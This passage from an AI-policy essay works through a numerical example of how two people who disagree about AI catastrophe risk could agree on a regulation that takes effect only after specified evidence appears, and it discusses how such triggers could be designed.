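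Suppose an official thinks Yael and Blake are equally likely to be right. The official's estimate is 11.6%, too low for the rule. The finding would raise it to 20.7%, partly because Yael thought the finding was twice as likely as Blake did, so it would also be evidence that Yael is the better guide. Without the finding, the estimate would fall to 8.8%. The official's decision therefore depends on the answer, unlike Yael's and Blake's.

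The table shows what each of them expects to gain if the government adopts the rule now or commits to adopting it only after the finding. It assumes that the later rule would be fully effective.

| | Rule now | Rule only after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yael | +3.5 | +2.3 |
| Blake | −7.9 | −1.2 |
| Official | −2.2 | +0.55 |

Yael prefers the rule now but would much rather have the commitment than no rule. Blake prefers no rule but expects the commitment to cost far less than immediate regulation. They could reach this compromise without agreeing on the risk of catastrophe or what the finding would mean.

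A law could also include several triggers, so that each camp would recognize at least one as serious evidence. It could specify which developments would end the rule, such as a solution to alignment. Triggers based on surveys of researchers or superforecasters would be risky, because respondents who knew their answers would decide a policy could skew their estimates to get the result they wanted.

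The wording of a trigger also affects the bargain. If the law counted only behavior that a model showed unprompted in the real world, Blake would expect the commitment to be less of a burden, because Blake thought such behavior far less likely. But Yael might expect less benefit from it, because the rule would be less likely to take effect and the evidence might come too late for it to work.
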